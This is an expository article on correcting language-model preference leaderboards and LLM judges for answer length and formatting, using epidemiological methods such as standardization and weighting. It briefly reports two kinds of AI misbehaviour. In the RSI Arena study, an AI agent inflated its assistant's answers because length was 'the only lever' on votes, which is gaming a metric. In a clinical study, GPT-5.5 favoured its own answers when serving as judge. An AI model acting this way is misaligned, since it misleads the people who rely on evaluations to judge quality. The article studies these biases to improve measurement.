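# Adjusting preference evaluations of language models for length and formatting with methods from epidemiology

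## Pairwise win rates and the three roles a third variable can play

In a preference evaluation, a person or a language model reads two answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Enough of these choices, spread over enough models, yield a ranking. The format is popular because much of what people want from a language model, such as a cover letter or a plain explanation of a diagnosis, can't be marked right or wrong against an answer key.

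Readers respond to how an answer looks as well as to its content. Longer answers tend to win, as do answers with headings, lists and bold phrases. Since 2024, the people behind two prominent rankings have tried to remove the effects of such style features, meaning measurable surface properties of an answer, from their scores. Their methods closely resemble those of epidemiology, which has long faced the same problem. For example, smokers differ from non-smokers in age, income and other habits, so a raw comparison of the two groups' health mixes the effects of these differences with the effect of smoking. Statistical adjustment can separate these effects, but it can also make the comparison more misleading, depending on which variables affect which.

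### Where the comparisons come from

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which the model under test and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. A language model acting as judge then compares the two answers to each instruction.

Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two randomly chosen models. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard listed 427 models, based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

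A visitor to Arena types any prompt and sees two replies side by side, without the models' names. The visitor votes for one of them, chooses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting until a winner emerges. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the visitor cast it while the models were anonymous. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for pairwise votes because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading scale, and much easier to ask each of them which of two replies they prefer.

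The site chooses models at random, but not always with equal probability. The early design concentrated votes on pairs of similar strength, because their order is hardest to determine. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now describes a selection that typically gives every public model the same chance, with some adjustments. In both versions, the score calculation reweights votes to offset uneven sampling, so a vote on a rarely shown pair counts for more. Visitors have no say in which two models answer in either version.

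AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge instead of a crowd. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up. The instructions resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. GPT-4 Turbo writes the baseline answers, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability, for each instruction, that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline. The benchmark's designers randomized the order of the two answers to cancel any preference for one position. They did not adjust for length or style, because human raters had shown preferences similar to the judge's in the data the designers analysed.

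Language-model judges are appealing because they are cheap. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) put their cost at orders of magnitude below that of human annotators, and describe pairwise judging by a language model as a default tool for ranking chatbots and filtering their output. Human votes still carry some authority, and Dubois and colleagues treat Arena as the "silver standard" that their cheap benchmark is meant to approximate.

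### From votes to scores

A win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins or, where the judge gives probabilities, its average probability of winning. For AlpacaEval the formula is

win rate(m, b) = 100 × average over instructions x of f(z_m, z_b, x)

where z_m and z_b are the answers of the tested model m and the baseline b to instruction x, and f is the judge's probability of preferring z_m. If the judge returned 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3 on four instructions, the win rate would be 60%. Swapping the two models would turn 60% into 40%, and a baseline compared with itself scores 50%. AlpacaEval's official leaderboard does not sort by this raw figure, as *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) notes. It sorts by the length-controlled win rate, a prediction of what the figure would be if both answers had the same length.

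A win rate means little without the name of the opponent. AlpacaEval gets round this by having only one. On Arena, 427 models make 90,951 possible pairings, and a model that happened to meet weak opponents would post a flattering average. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each contestant one score and predicts the winner from the difference between two scores:

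P(A wins) = logistic(score A − score B), where logistic(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Leaderboards usually rescale the scores to resemble chess ratings. On that scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1 (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, *What Wins a Vote?*, 2026), so multiplying a gap in points by ln(10)/400, or about 0.00576, converts it back to a gap in scores. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena's text leaderboard with 1,527 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507. The gap of 20 points becomes 0.115, and logistic(0.115) is 0.529, so the leader should win about 53 votes in 100 against the fifth-place model.

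Having one score per model also lets the method predict the results of matches that never took place. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1, and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, then A's predicted odds against C are 6 to 1. However, a single score per model cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Chiang and colleagues treat the scores as the best fit of the formula to the votes, and compute error bars that remain valid even when the votes don't follow the formula exactly.

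The scores are estimated with ordinary logistic regression. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column of the left-hand model, −1 in the column of the right-hand model and zeros everywhere else. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won. The regression finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding a constant to all of them changes no prediction, and the analyst has to choose a zero point. The thousand or so points in a published rating therefore have no meaning on their own. LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic".

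A regression can include more variables, such as the difference in length between the two answers. Arena adds several such variables and calls this style control, which became the leaderboard's default view in May 2025 according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The forecast of 53 votes in 100 therefore applies only to pairs of answers that do not differ in the style features Arena measures. We cannot determine from the regression whether this is a better forecast of anything we care about, because that is a causal question.

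### Confounder, mediator, collider

Epidemiologists want to know whether an exposure, such as smoking, changes an outcome, such as gum disease, and they spend much of their effort on third variables that complicate this question. In a preference evaluation, the exposure is which model wrote the answer, the outcome is the vote, and length is a third variable.

In *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) define a cause as anything that changes the outcome when altered. Like much of their field, they draw their causal assumptions as diagrams, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A missing arrow means they assume that one variable has no direct effect on the other.

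In the opening example, people without gum disease own more bookshelves than people with it. The finding holds up for years in large, representative samples, but bookshelves don't prevent gum disease. People of higher socioeconomic position buy more books and can also afford regular dental care. The diagram has arrows from socioeconomic position to both bookshelves and gum disease, but none from bookshelves to gum disease.

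Socioeconomic position is a **confounder** here. It causes both the thing compared and the outcome, so the two are associated even if neither causes the other. The rule is to adjust for confounders, for example by comparing owners of many and few bookshelves within the same income band, where the association should fade. Collecting more data of the same kind would only make the misleading number more precise.

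It is better still to prevent confounding, as randomized trials do. Chance decides who gets the treatment, so neither the patients' age or income nor anything the researchers failed to measure can influence it. Choosing models at random on Arena has a similar effect. But on Compar:IA, the French government's arena and the source of the votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed, users had picked the two models themselves in 19% of the decisive votes. If people with programming questions kept picking one particular model, topic would be a confounder, because it would influence both which model answered and how well it did.

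Smoking raises inflammation throughout the body, and inflammation harms the gums, so the arrows run from smoking to inflammation to gum damage. A separate arrow runs straight from smoking to gum damage and represents every route that bypasses inflammation. Inflammation is a **mediator**, a variable on the causal path between the thing being compared and the outcome. Epidemiologists call the effect through inflammation the indirect effect and the effect through all other routes the direct effect. Together they make up the total effect.

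In an invented example, smoking deepens the pockets around the teeth by 1 millimetre, and 0.4 millimetres of this comes through inflammation, the mediator. Adjusting for inflammation means comparing smokers with non-smokers who have the same level of it, which in the simplest case shrinks the difference to 0.6 millimetres. A biologist who wonders what smoking does apart from inflammation needs this smaller number, but a smoker deciding whether to quit needs the full 1 millimetre, because smoking will cause the inflammation too. Adjusting for a mediator is therefore appropriate only when one wants a direct effect. *Childhood socioeconomic position and cardiometabolic risk in young adulthood*, a study of how early disadvantage affects later health, does not adjust for intermediate variables because doing so would understate the effect.

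A **collider** is a variable with two or more causes. Conditioning on it, whether by restricting the sample to one of its values, splitting the data on it or adding it to a regression, can create a false association between those causes. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, the collider is gum disease, which is caused by dental plaque and by a faulty immune response. Imagine 400 people, 100 with heavy plaque only, 100 with the immune fault only, 100 with both and 100 with neither. Suppose that either problem is enough to cause the disease and that nothing else does, so a clinic that treats everyone with the disease sees 300 patients. All 100 patients with clean teeth have the immune fault, compared with only 100 of the 200 patients with heavy plaque. Clean teeth are therefore associated with the immune fault among the patients, even though the two are unrelated in the full group of 400,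 where half the people with clean teeth and half of those with heavy plaque have the fault. The association appears because the clinic admits only people with the disease, which is why the rule for colliders is not to condition on them.

The three kinds of variable can look exactly alike in the data. Each may correlate with both the exposure and the outcome, and each will change the estimate when an analyst adds it to the regression. *The role of causal reasoning and directed acyclic graphs in multivariable regression* distinguishes them by their position in the causal structure, not their statistical behaviour. For example, in *Reevaluating the protective effect of smoking on preeclampsia risk*, both smoking and preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, can lead to kidney disease. Kidney disease will therefore correlate with both, as a confounder would, but adjusting for it would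 introduce bias because it is their common effect. The same paper gives a stricter test for a confounder than correlation. The variable must be a risk factor for the outcome in its own right, the exposure must not affect it, and it must not lie on the path between the exposure and the outcome.

### What researchers call length

Researchers apply these terms inconsistently to answer length. In their abstract, Dubois and colleagues count the preference for longer outputs among the "known confounders" of automatic evaluation. A few sentences later, they list the difference in length among the "mediators we want to control for", and their method section separates a direct effect of the model's quality from indirect effects that pass through length. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the post that introduced style control, give response length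 as their example of a confounding variable, but add that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' preferences, examines length, headers, lists, bold text and citations under the heading "Confounder analysis".

Researchers who intervene on a model themselves may find "mediator" the more natural term for length. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers took Gemma, a language model from Google, and removed a pattern of internal activity associated with recognizing emotions. The replies then averaged 66 words, compared with 100 when the researchers removed random patterns instead. Because the replies became shorter after the intervention, the researchers treated length as "a potential mediator". A judge gave the altered model lower scores for empathy, but on one of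 the judge's scales, most of the drop disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length and prompt. A separate classifier that does not reward length still registered a drop. The researchers concluded that the judge's lower scores were partly due to length.

Whether to adjust for length depends on which of the three roles it plays. If length is a confounder, a ranking that ignores it is biased. If it is a mediator, the raw ranking already measures which model's answers people prefer as written, and adjusting for length answers a different question. Zilinskas and colleagues warn that length may reflect completeness, in which case controlling for it removes useful information about quality along with any bias. Li and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A collider cannot be ruled out either, because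 both the prompt and the model influence how long an answer is.

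## How much length and formatting move votes and judges

Researchers use the name "length bias" for three different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

- Longer answers win more often. A tally of past votes is enough to show this, and it includes every case in which the longer answer won because it was more complete.
- Padding wins, meaning that extra words improve an answer's chances even when they add no content. Showing this takes an experiment with a short and a padded version of the same answer.
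- A judge likes length more than people do. Showing this takes a judge's verdicts and people's votes on the same pairs.

Any of these can be true without the others. If voters reward completeness and recognize padding, longer answers will win more often even though padding doesn't help them win. If a judge favors padding as much as the public does, its verdicts accurately reflect a human bias.

The early evidence comes from systems that are now old. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) recounts that researchers found in 2023 that reward models, which score answers during a language model's training, gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. GPT-4, as a judge, also favoured the longer of two answers of comparable quality. More recent studies confirm that people tend to prefer longer answers, but their results for model judges conflict.

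### People's votes

In *RSI Arena*, ten AI agents each turned the same unfinished model from NVIDIA into a chat assistant. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which assistant had written which. NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same model, served as a reference. Each agent then received the votes on its assistant and had three more days to improve it before a second round of voting in October 2026.

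In the first stage, voters chose the longer answer in 72% of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of different lengths. The share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The increase may partly reflect failed answers, which tend to appear in very uneven pairs. The assistant trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which came last, wrote fewer than 150 characters in 21% of its answers, and people who voted against such short replies may not have been objecting to their length.

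The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry regression with four style features to separate the effects of length, formatting and each model's overall strength. Each feature is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, rescaled so that one unit is one standard deviation. The table gives the coefficients with 95% intervals.

| Style feature | Stage 1 (795 votes) | Stage 2 (1,096 votes) |
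|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) |
| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) |
| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) |
| Bold phrases | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) |

If two models have equal ratings and their answers match on the other features, the answer with a length advantage of one standard deviation has a 54% chance of winning in Stage 1 and a 60% chance in Stage 2. The length coefficient Arena published in 2024 (0.249) lies within both intervals.

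These effects are much smaller than the raw 72% suggests. One reason is that the regression also gives each model a score. In Stage 1, models that wrote longer answers tended to have higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.78 before adjusting for style), so the regression attributes part of the success of long answers to those models' scores. It attributes another part to lists and bold phrases, which are usually more common in long answers. The regression divides the credit according to which variables best predict the votes, and this may not match people's reasons for voting.

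The effect of length also more than doubled between the stages, and the effect of bold phrases vanished. The intervals overlap, so chance could explain much of the change, but the assistants and the questions had changed too. It would be unwise to treat any of these numbers as a fixed measure of human taste.

Some of the agents noticed the pattern. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and changed its assistant's instructions and training examples to encourage longer answers. The median answer of the DeepSeek-trained assistant grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its deficit against NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35, even after adjustment for style. But the median answer of GPT-6 Astra's assistant fell from 519 tokens to 305 and the assistant stayed level with NVIDIA's, while Step 5 Preview's assistant gained 98 points with almost no change in length. All of the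 agents had extra training time as well as feedback, so these changes do not isolate the effect of length.

Clinicians also tend to choose longer answers. By November 2025, 357 of them had cast 1,571 votes on *MedArena*, each on answers to a medical question the clinician had asked. The preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. In the regression, though, the coefficient for length was only 0.118 (interval −0.073 to 0.322). The researchers concluded that length doesn't meaningfully contribute to perceived quality after controlling for other factors. That conclusion is too strong, because the interval includes not only zero but also the estimate from the first stage of *RSI Arena* and most of the range that would matter in practice.

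Formatting had clearer effects on the clinicians' votes. Bold text helped (0.631, interval 0.297 to 1.008) and lists hurt (−0.399, interval −0.751 to −0.053), whereas lists helped in both stages of *RSI Arena*. Doctors may dislike lists, but the result could also come from how the researchers counted them. *MedArena* counts a list item wherever a hyphen or an asterisk comes before a space. Taken literally, this rule also counts the asterisks that close many bold phrases. When two features overlap like this, a regression can give them large coefficients of opposite sign.

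Clinicians explained 153 of their votes in writing. About a third of these explanations mentioned depth and detail, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. One clinician found a response unwieldy and wanted "a brief answer". Detailed responses are usually longer, so length may reflect completeness here, as Zilinskas and colleagues warn it can.

In a third study, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,156 comparisons by 149 US physicians. The physicians compared four AI systems' answers to 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice, each judging questions from their own specialty. They rated accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness separately. The outcome is the win difference, which is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

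For each system, Feng and colleagues split the comparisons by whether its answer was longer or shorter than its rival's. On completeness, Claude Opus 4.8 had a win difference of −39 points when its answer was shorter and +16 when it was longer. The corresponding figures were −41 and +29 for GPT-5.5, −37 and +18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and +12 and +55 for OpenEvidence, a specialized medical tool that did best overall. Physicians could be expected to find longer answers more complete, but they also tended to rate them as more accurate. On accuracy, the win difference was 19 to 32 points higher when a system's answer was longer, depending on the system.

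Differences in opponents may explain part of these gaps. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons and also had the worst results, so the other systems met this weak opponent more often in the half where their own answers were longer. Feng and colleagues weighted all pairings equally in their overall results, but equal weighting removes this problem only if it is recomputed within each half. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the physicians, although the authors have no affiliation with the company and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. The company's involvement is a bigger concern for OpenEvidence's overall lead than for the split by length.

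In all three studies, people chose longer answers more often. None of the studies included a test where voters saw a padded copy of the same answer, so the results don't establish whether people reward padding.

### Two audits of judges

Two audits from 2026 seem to contradict each other about judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether judges favor padding. A language model expanded 50 base answers from an average of 64 words to an average of 178 without adding facts, and five judges compared the two versions. Since the content was meant to be the same, an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. The score was between +0.24 and +0.44 for three judges, near zero for GPT-4o and slightly negative for Claude Sonnet 4.

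Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on 2,391 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which experts have compared answers by different chatbots. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict stayed below 0.011 for every judge. The researchers concluded that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023.

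The disagreement does not come from testing different models, because all five of Soumik's judges are among the 21.

| Judge | Padding, plain prompt (Soumik) | Padding, elaborate prompt (Soumik) | Formatting, plain prompt (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | +0.40 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | +0.76 | 0.0025 |
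| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | +0.72 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | +0.10 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.68 | 0.0035 |

Both results can be right, because the audits measured different things. Soumik tried to make the content equal, so the judge had little but length to choose on. The MT-Bench answers often differ in quality, so a judge can choose by quality most of the time and favor the longer answer only when the two are close in quality. Norman and colleagues define verbosity bias as preferring longer answers regardless of quality, but their correlation does not hold quality fixed. It measures whether longer answers win more often on MT-Bench, which is little evidence of whether judges reward padding.

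An invented example shows how much this explanation can account for. Suppose that in 800 of 1,000 pairs one answer is clearly better and always wins, and that half of these better answers are the longer ones. In the other 200 pairs the content is equal, and the judge picks the longer answer 72% of the time, which is a bias score of +0.44. The longer answer then wins 400 + 144 = 544 of the 1,000 pairs, and the correlation between being longer and winning is about 0.09. This is far below 0.44, but still about eight times the largest value in the 21-judge audit, 0.011. The correlation would fall to 0.011 only if pairs with equal content were very rare (about 25 in 1,000), or if the better answer was the shorter one often enough to offset the judge's bias toward length.

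Correlations of this kind are not always tiny. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), a similar measure averaged about +0.25 across four judges, and the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs.

Norman and colleagues' values are also smaller than chance alone would suggest. With 2,391 pairs, a judge unaffected by length would typically show a correlation of 0.01 to 0.02, positive or negative, yet most of the 21 values are below 0.005. The judges rated the same pairs, so these are not 21 independent results, but the narrow range is still a reason to check the calculation. Each judge rated every pair in both orders. If an analysis reverses the length difference for the second order but not the verdict, the two halves of the data cancel out and any judge will appear unaffected by length. The paper's formula does not specify how the two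 orders were combined.

Soumik's numbers also need caution. With only 50 pairs, Claude's score of −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, a margin that could easily be chance. In 16 of the pairs, the answer meant to be padded came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was the original. In a control with 25 more pairs, Soumik cut comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time, which suggests that the judges were competent.

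A judge's length bias also depends on the prompt. The elaborate prompt in the table asks for step-by-step reasoning and scores on five criteria, including completeness, and presents each pair in both orders. With this prompt, all five judges favoured the longer answer, including Claude and GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning alone moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt and suppressed reasoning in the models that normally do it, and they warn against concluding that verbosity bias has been solved. Neither audit covers models released since the spring of 2026. A claim that a judge has no length bias therefore requires a test of that model with the prompt it will use.

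Formatting had a larger effect than padding on every judge except Llama. Soumik presented the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type, and four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. The preference depended on the topic. Claude chose the formatted version every time for mathematics and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing. Structure may make technical answers easier to read, so some of this preference could be reasonable.

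### Judges compared with people

Soumik and one other person checked the formatting result by reading 30 of the pairs themselves, and they chose the formatted version 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time. The two readers agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so the human figure is imprecise, but only a large error would explain the difference between it and the figures for the most extreme judges.

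In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice in 419 test cases. In 248 of these (59%), the person preferred the concise answer and GPT-4o the longer one. Llama-4's disagreements were split almost evenly between longer and more concise answers. GPT-4o therefore favoured length more than people did when judging ordinary answers, although it neither favoured nor penalised padding in Soumik's plain-prompt test.

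Model judges can also favour shorter answers than human judges do. Feng and colleagues had three language models judge the same clinical answers as the physicians. The models agreed with the physicians most closely on completeness, where both tended to prefer longer answers. On accuracy and clinical utility, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, which were usually the shorter ones and which the physicians ranked last.

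## Standardization and stratification, worked through on win rates

When a model that writes long answers has a high win rate, one check is to group its comparisons by length and look at the win rate in each group. Epidemiologists call the groups strata and the grouping **stratification**. **Standardization** then averages the win rates across strata into one number, using the same weights for every model being compared. Both methods use only simple arithmetic, which makes their assumptions and failures easy to see.

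### Age-standardized death rates

Standardization dates from 1841. Around that time, people studying mortality noticed that a town could have a lower death rate than the nation at every age and still have a higher death rate overall, because its residents were older. Curtin and Klein's *Direct Standardization (Age-Adjusted Death Rates)* (1995) illustrates the problem with two invented communities of 10,000 people each.

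| Age | Residents of A | Deaths per 1,000 in A | Residents of B | Deaths per 1,000 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–34 | 1,000 | 20 | 6,000 | 30 |
| 35–64 | 3,000 | 40 | 3,000 | 50 |
| 65 and over | 6,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 70 |
| All ages | 10,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 40 |

B has the higher death rate in every age group but the lower rate overall, because only 10% of its residents are 65 or older, compared with 60% of A's. To remove the effect of age, Curtin and Klein apply both communities' rates to one standard population, in which 30% of people are under 35, 30% are between 35 and 64, and 40% are older:

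Community A: 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.4 × 60 = 42 deaths per 1,000

Community B: 0.3 × 30 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 70 = 52 deaths per 1,000

This is direct standardization. The results are hypothetical rates, useful only for comparison with other rates computed with the same standard population. In 1995, US health statisticians still used the 1940 age distribution because a new standard would have made their figures incomparable with those already published.

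The choice of standard usually has little effect on which population does better. B is worse than A at every age, so it would do worse with any standard population. But cancer death rates in the United States were falling among younger people and rising among older ones, so a young standard population could make the overall trend look flat or even downward, while an older one made it rise much more. When the choice of standard changes the comparison in this way, Curtin and Klein recommend comparing the age groups one by one instead of standardizing.

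### A thousand comparisons

For win rates, the strata are groups of comparisons instead of age groups, and the formula is the same:

standardized win rate = sum over strata of (reference share × win rate in the stratum)

Suppose a model is compared with a fixed baseline 1,000 times. Its answer is much longer than the baseline's in 600 comparisons, similar in length in 300 and shorter in 100.

| Model's answer | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate | Standard error |
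|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much longer | 600 | 390 | 65% | 1.9 points |
| Similar | 300 | 150 | 50% | 2.9 points |
| Shorter | 100 | 30 | 30% | 4.6 points |
| All | 1,000 | 570 | 57% | 1.6 points |

The raw win rate of 57% is a weighted average of the win rates in the three strata (0.6 × 65 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.1 × 30). The weights depend on how often the model's answers fall in each stratum, so a model with the same three win rates but shorter answers would score lower. If the strata are weighted equally for every model, this model's win rate is (65 + 50 + 30) / 3 = 48.3%.

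The standardized figure is the win rate the model would have if the three situations were equally common and its win rate in each stayed the same. Whether a version of the model that wrote less would win at those rates is a separate, causal question.

An analyst could also report only the stratum with similar lengths, where the model wins 50%. Hernán and Robins (2024), in the textbook *Causal Inference*, call this method restriction. It requires no choice of reference shares, but it ignores 700 of the 1,000 comparisons. It also gives a slightly different answer from standardization, because the model's win rate falls more when its responses are shorter (20 points) than it rises when they are longer (15 points). AlpacaEval's designers considered a standardized figure, the length-balanced win rate, before they chose a regression.

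Standardization also makes the result less precise. The variance of the standardized win rate is the sum of the strata's win-rate variances, each multiplied by the square of that stratum's reference share. The win rate for shorter answers is the least certain of the three because it comes from only 100 comparisons. Its weight rises from one tenth in the raw figure to one third in the standardized one, where it accounts for 63% of the variance. The standard error therefore rises from about 1.6 points to 1.9. Discarding a third of the comparisons would make the raw win rate equally imprecise.

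The 95% interval for the raw win rate runs from 54% to 60%, so the model seems clearly better than the baseline. The interval for the standardized win rate runs from about 45% to 52%, so either of the two could be better.

The result also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between strata. In the "much longer" stratum, one model's responses could be twice as long and another's five times as long, and standardization does not adjust for differences within a stratum. Narrower strata reduce this problem, but each contains fewer comparisons.

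### Weighting each comparison

There is another way to get 48.3%, which doesn't involve computing a win rate for each stratum. Each comparison gets a weight equal to the reference share of its stratum divided by the share in the data:

- Much longer: 0.333 / 0.6 = 0.56
- Similar: 0.333 / 0.3 = 1.11
- Shorter: 0.333 / 0.1 = 3.33

The weights of all the comparisons add up to 1,000, and the weights of the wins add up to 216.7 + 166.7 + 100 = 483.3, so the weighted win rate is again 48.3%. One win with a shorter answer now counts as much as six wins with much longer answers.

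This method, inverse probability weighting, gives each example more weight the rarer its situation is in the data. Hernán and Robins introduce it with an invented study of 20 heart patients. Seven of the 13 patients with a transplant die, compared with three of the seven without one, so transplants look harmful. But surgeons give transplants to nine of the 12 patients in critical condition and to only four of the eight others. Two thirds of the critical patients die with or without a transplant, and a quarter of the others die either way.

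A critical patient had a 75% chance of receiving a transplant, so each critical recipient gets a weight of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and the nine recipients represent all 12 critical patients. The other four recipients had a 50% chance, so each gets a weight of 2. With these weights, half of the patients die with a transplant. The same calculation for patients without a transplant also gives half, so the apparent harm disappears.

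Hernán and Robins prove that weighting and standardization always give the same result, as long as none of the probabilities involved is zero. That result is the effect of transplants only if, among patients in the same condition, those who got a transplant would have been as likely to survive without one as those who didn't get one, and the reverse. If surgeons preferred non-smokers, for example, and nobody recorded smoking, both methods would give the same wrong answer. We can't rule this out using only data on condition, treatment and survival.

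Arena may show new and leading models more often than others. It reweights votes to offset this, using the same method with pairs of models as the strata. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's contribution to the regression by the probability that the site would select that pair, which gives every pair the same total weight.

The weights matter much more because votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so no single set of scores fits every pair of models. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that contests between closely related models are more one-sided than the formula predicts. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against other opponents.

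When the formula is only approximate, an unweighted fit gives more influence to the pairs that appear most often, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this. Different rules for choosing pairs can then produce different rankings from the same underlying preferences, as Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*.

### Observed and expected wins

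Direct standardization requires a reasonably precise win rate in every stratum. Indirect standardization avoids this by taking the rates from a reference group. The analyst calculates how many wins those rates would produce in the actual mix of cases, then divides the observed number of wins by this expected number.

Hospital league tables are a familiar use of indirect standardization. A small hospital may treat too few patients in some risk groups for analysts to estimate its death rates for those groups. They can still estimate how many of its patients would have died at national rates and compare that with the actual deaths. In Curtin and Klein's example, community B would have had 300 deaths at community A's age-specific rates. It had 400, so the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 1.33.

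Suppose that all the models tested against the baseline, taken together, win 60% of comparisons when their answers are much longer, 50% when they are similar and 40% when they are shorter. With the invented model's mix of lengths, these rates would produce

600 × 0.60 + 300 × 0.50 + 100 × 0.40 = 550 wins

The model has 570 wins, so the ratio is 570/550, or 1.04. It won about 4% more often than an average model would have with the same mix of lengths.

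Direct standardization gives the opposite result. With equal weights, the average model scores 50% and the invented model 48.3%. The results differ because the invented model is better than average when its answers are much longer (65% against 60%) and worse when they are shorter (30% against 40%). The indirect method uses the model's own mix of answers, which are mostly long, so the advantage counts for more than it does with equal weights.

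As with the cancer trends, a single summary is inappropriate here, because whether the model is better or worse than average depends on the length of its answers. The honest course is to publish all three win rates.

Stratifying by length can reveal a pattern that does not show in an overall correlation. *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a study of systems that answer questions about code, compares scores from language-model judges with scores from people. Across all answers, the judges' scores rose slightly relative to the people's as answers got longer (a correlation of 0.179). That could suggest a steady preference for length, but the gap between judges and people narrowed and then widened across three length groups. The judges were harsher than people by 4.85 points on answers under 100 words, 1.16 points on answers of 100 to 300 words, and 3.06 points on longer ones.

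Indirect standardization has a further drawback for rankings because it can give different ratios to models that perform identically at every length. A second model might have the same win rates as the first (65%, 50% and 30%) but the opposite length pattern, with an answer that is much longer in 100 comparisons, similar in 300 and shorter in 600. It would win 395 comparisons against an expected 450, a ratio of 0.88, and so would appear to be below average while the first model appears to be above. Direct standardization gives both models 48.3%.

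The ratios differ because each model's expected wins depend on its own mix of lengths. For the same reason, Curtin and Klein warn that indirectly standardized rates may not be comparable across areas. Indirect standardization gives results that vary less by chance, and it can show whether one model does better than expected given the lengths it produces. It is less suited to a leaderboard, which has to compare models with each other.

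### Empty strata

If the model never writes the shorter answer, the 100 comparisons in that stratum disappear, leaving 540 wins in 900 comparisons. Direct standardization with equal weights still requires a win rate for shorter answers, but the data contain none. That rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the standardized win rate could be anywhere from 38.3% to 71.7%.

This is a failure of **positivity**, the requirement that every group in the comparison has observations in every stratum used. It is easy to overlook when the analyst uses weights, because only the 900 existing comparisons receive them and the software may report no error. Depending on how the software averages the weighted wins, the result is one of two misleading numbers:

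- 38.3%, if it divides by the number of comparisons. This treats the missing stratum as if the model had lost every comparison in it.
- 57.5%, if it divides by the sum of the weights. This is the average of the two remaining strata, and it is not comparable with another model's average over all three.

The usual remedy is restriction, in which the analyst drops the empty stratum for every model and states that the ranking covers only answers roughly as long as the baseline's or longer. Merging strata is another option, but it groups answers of quite different lengths. More data will help if the stratum is empty by chance, but not if the model never writes short answers.

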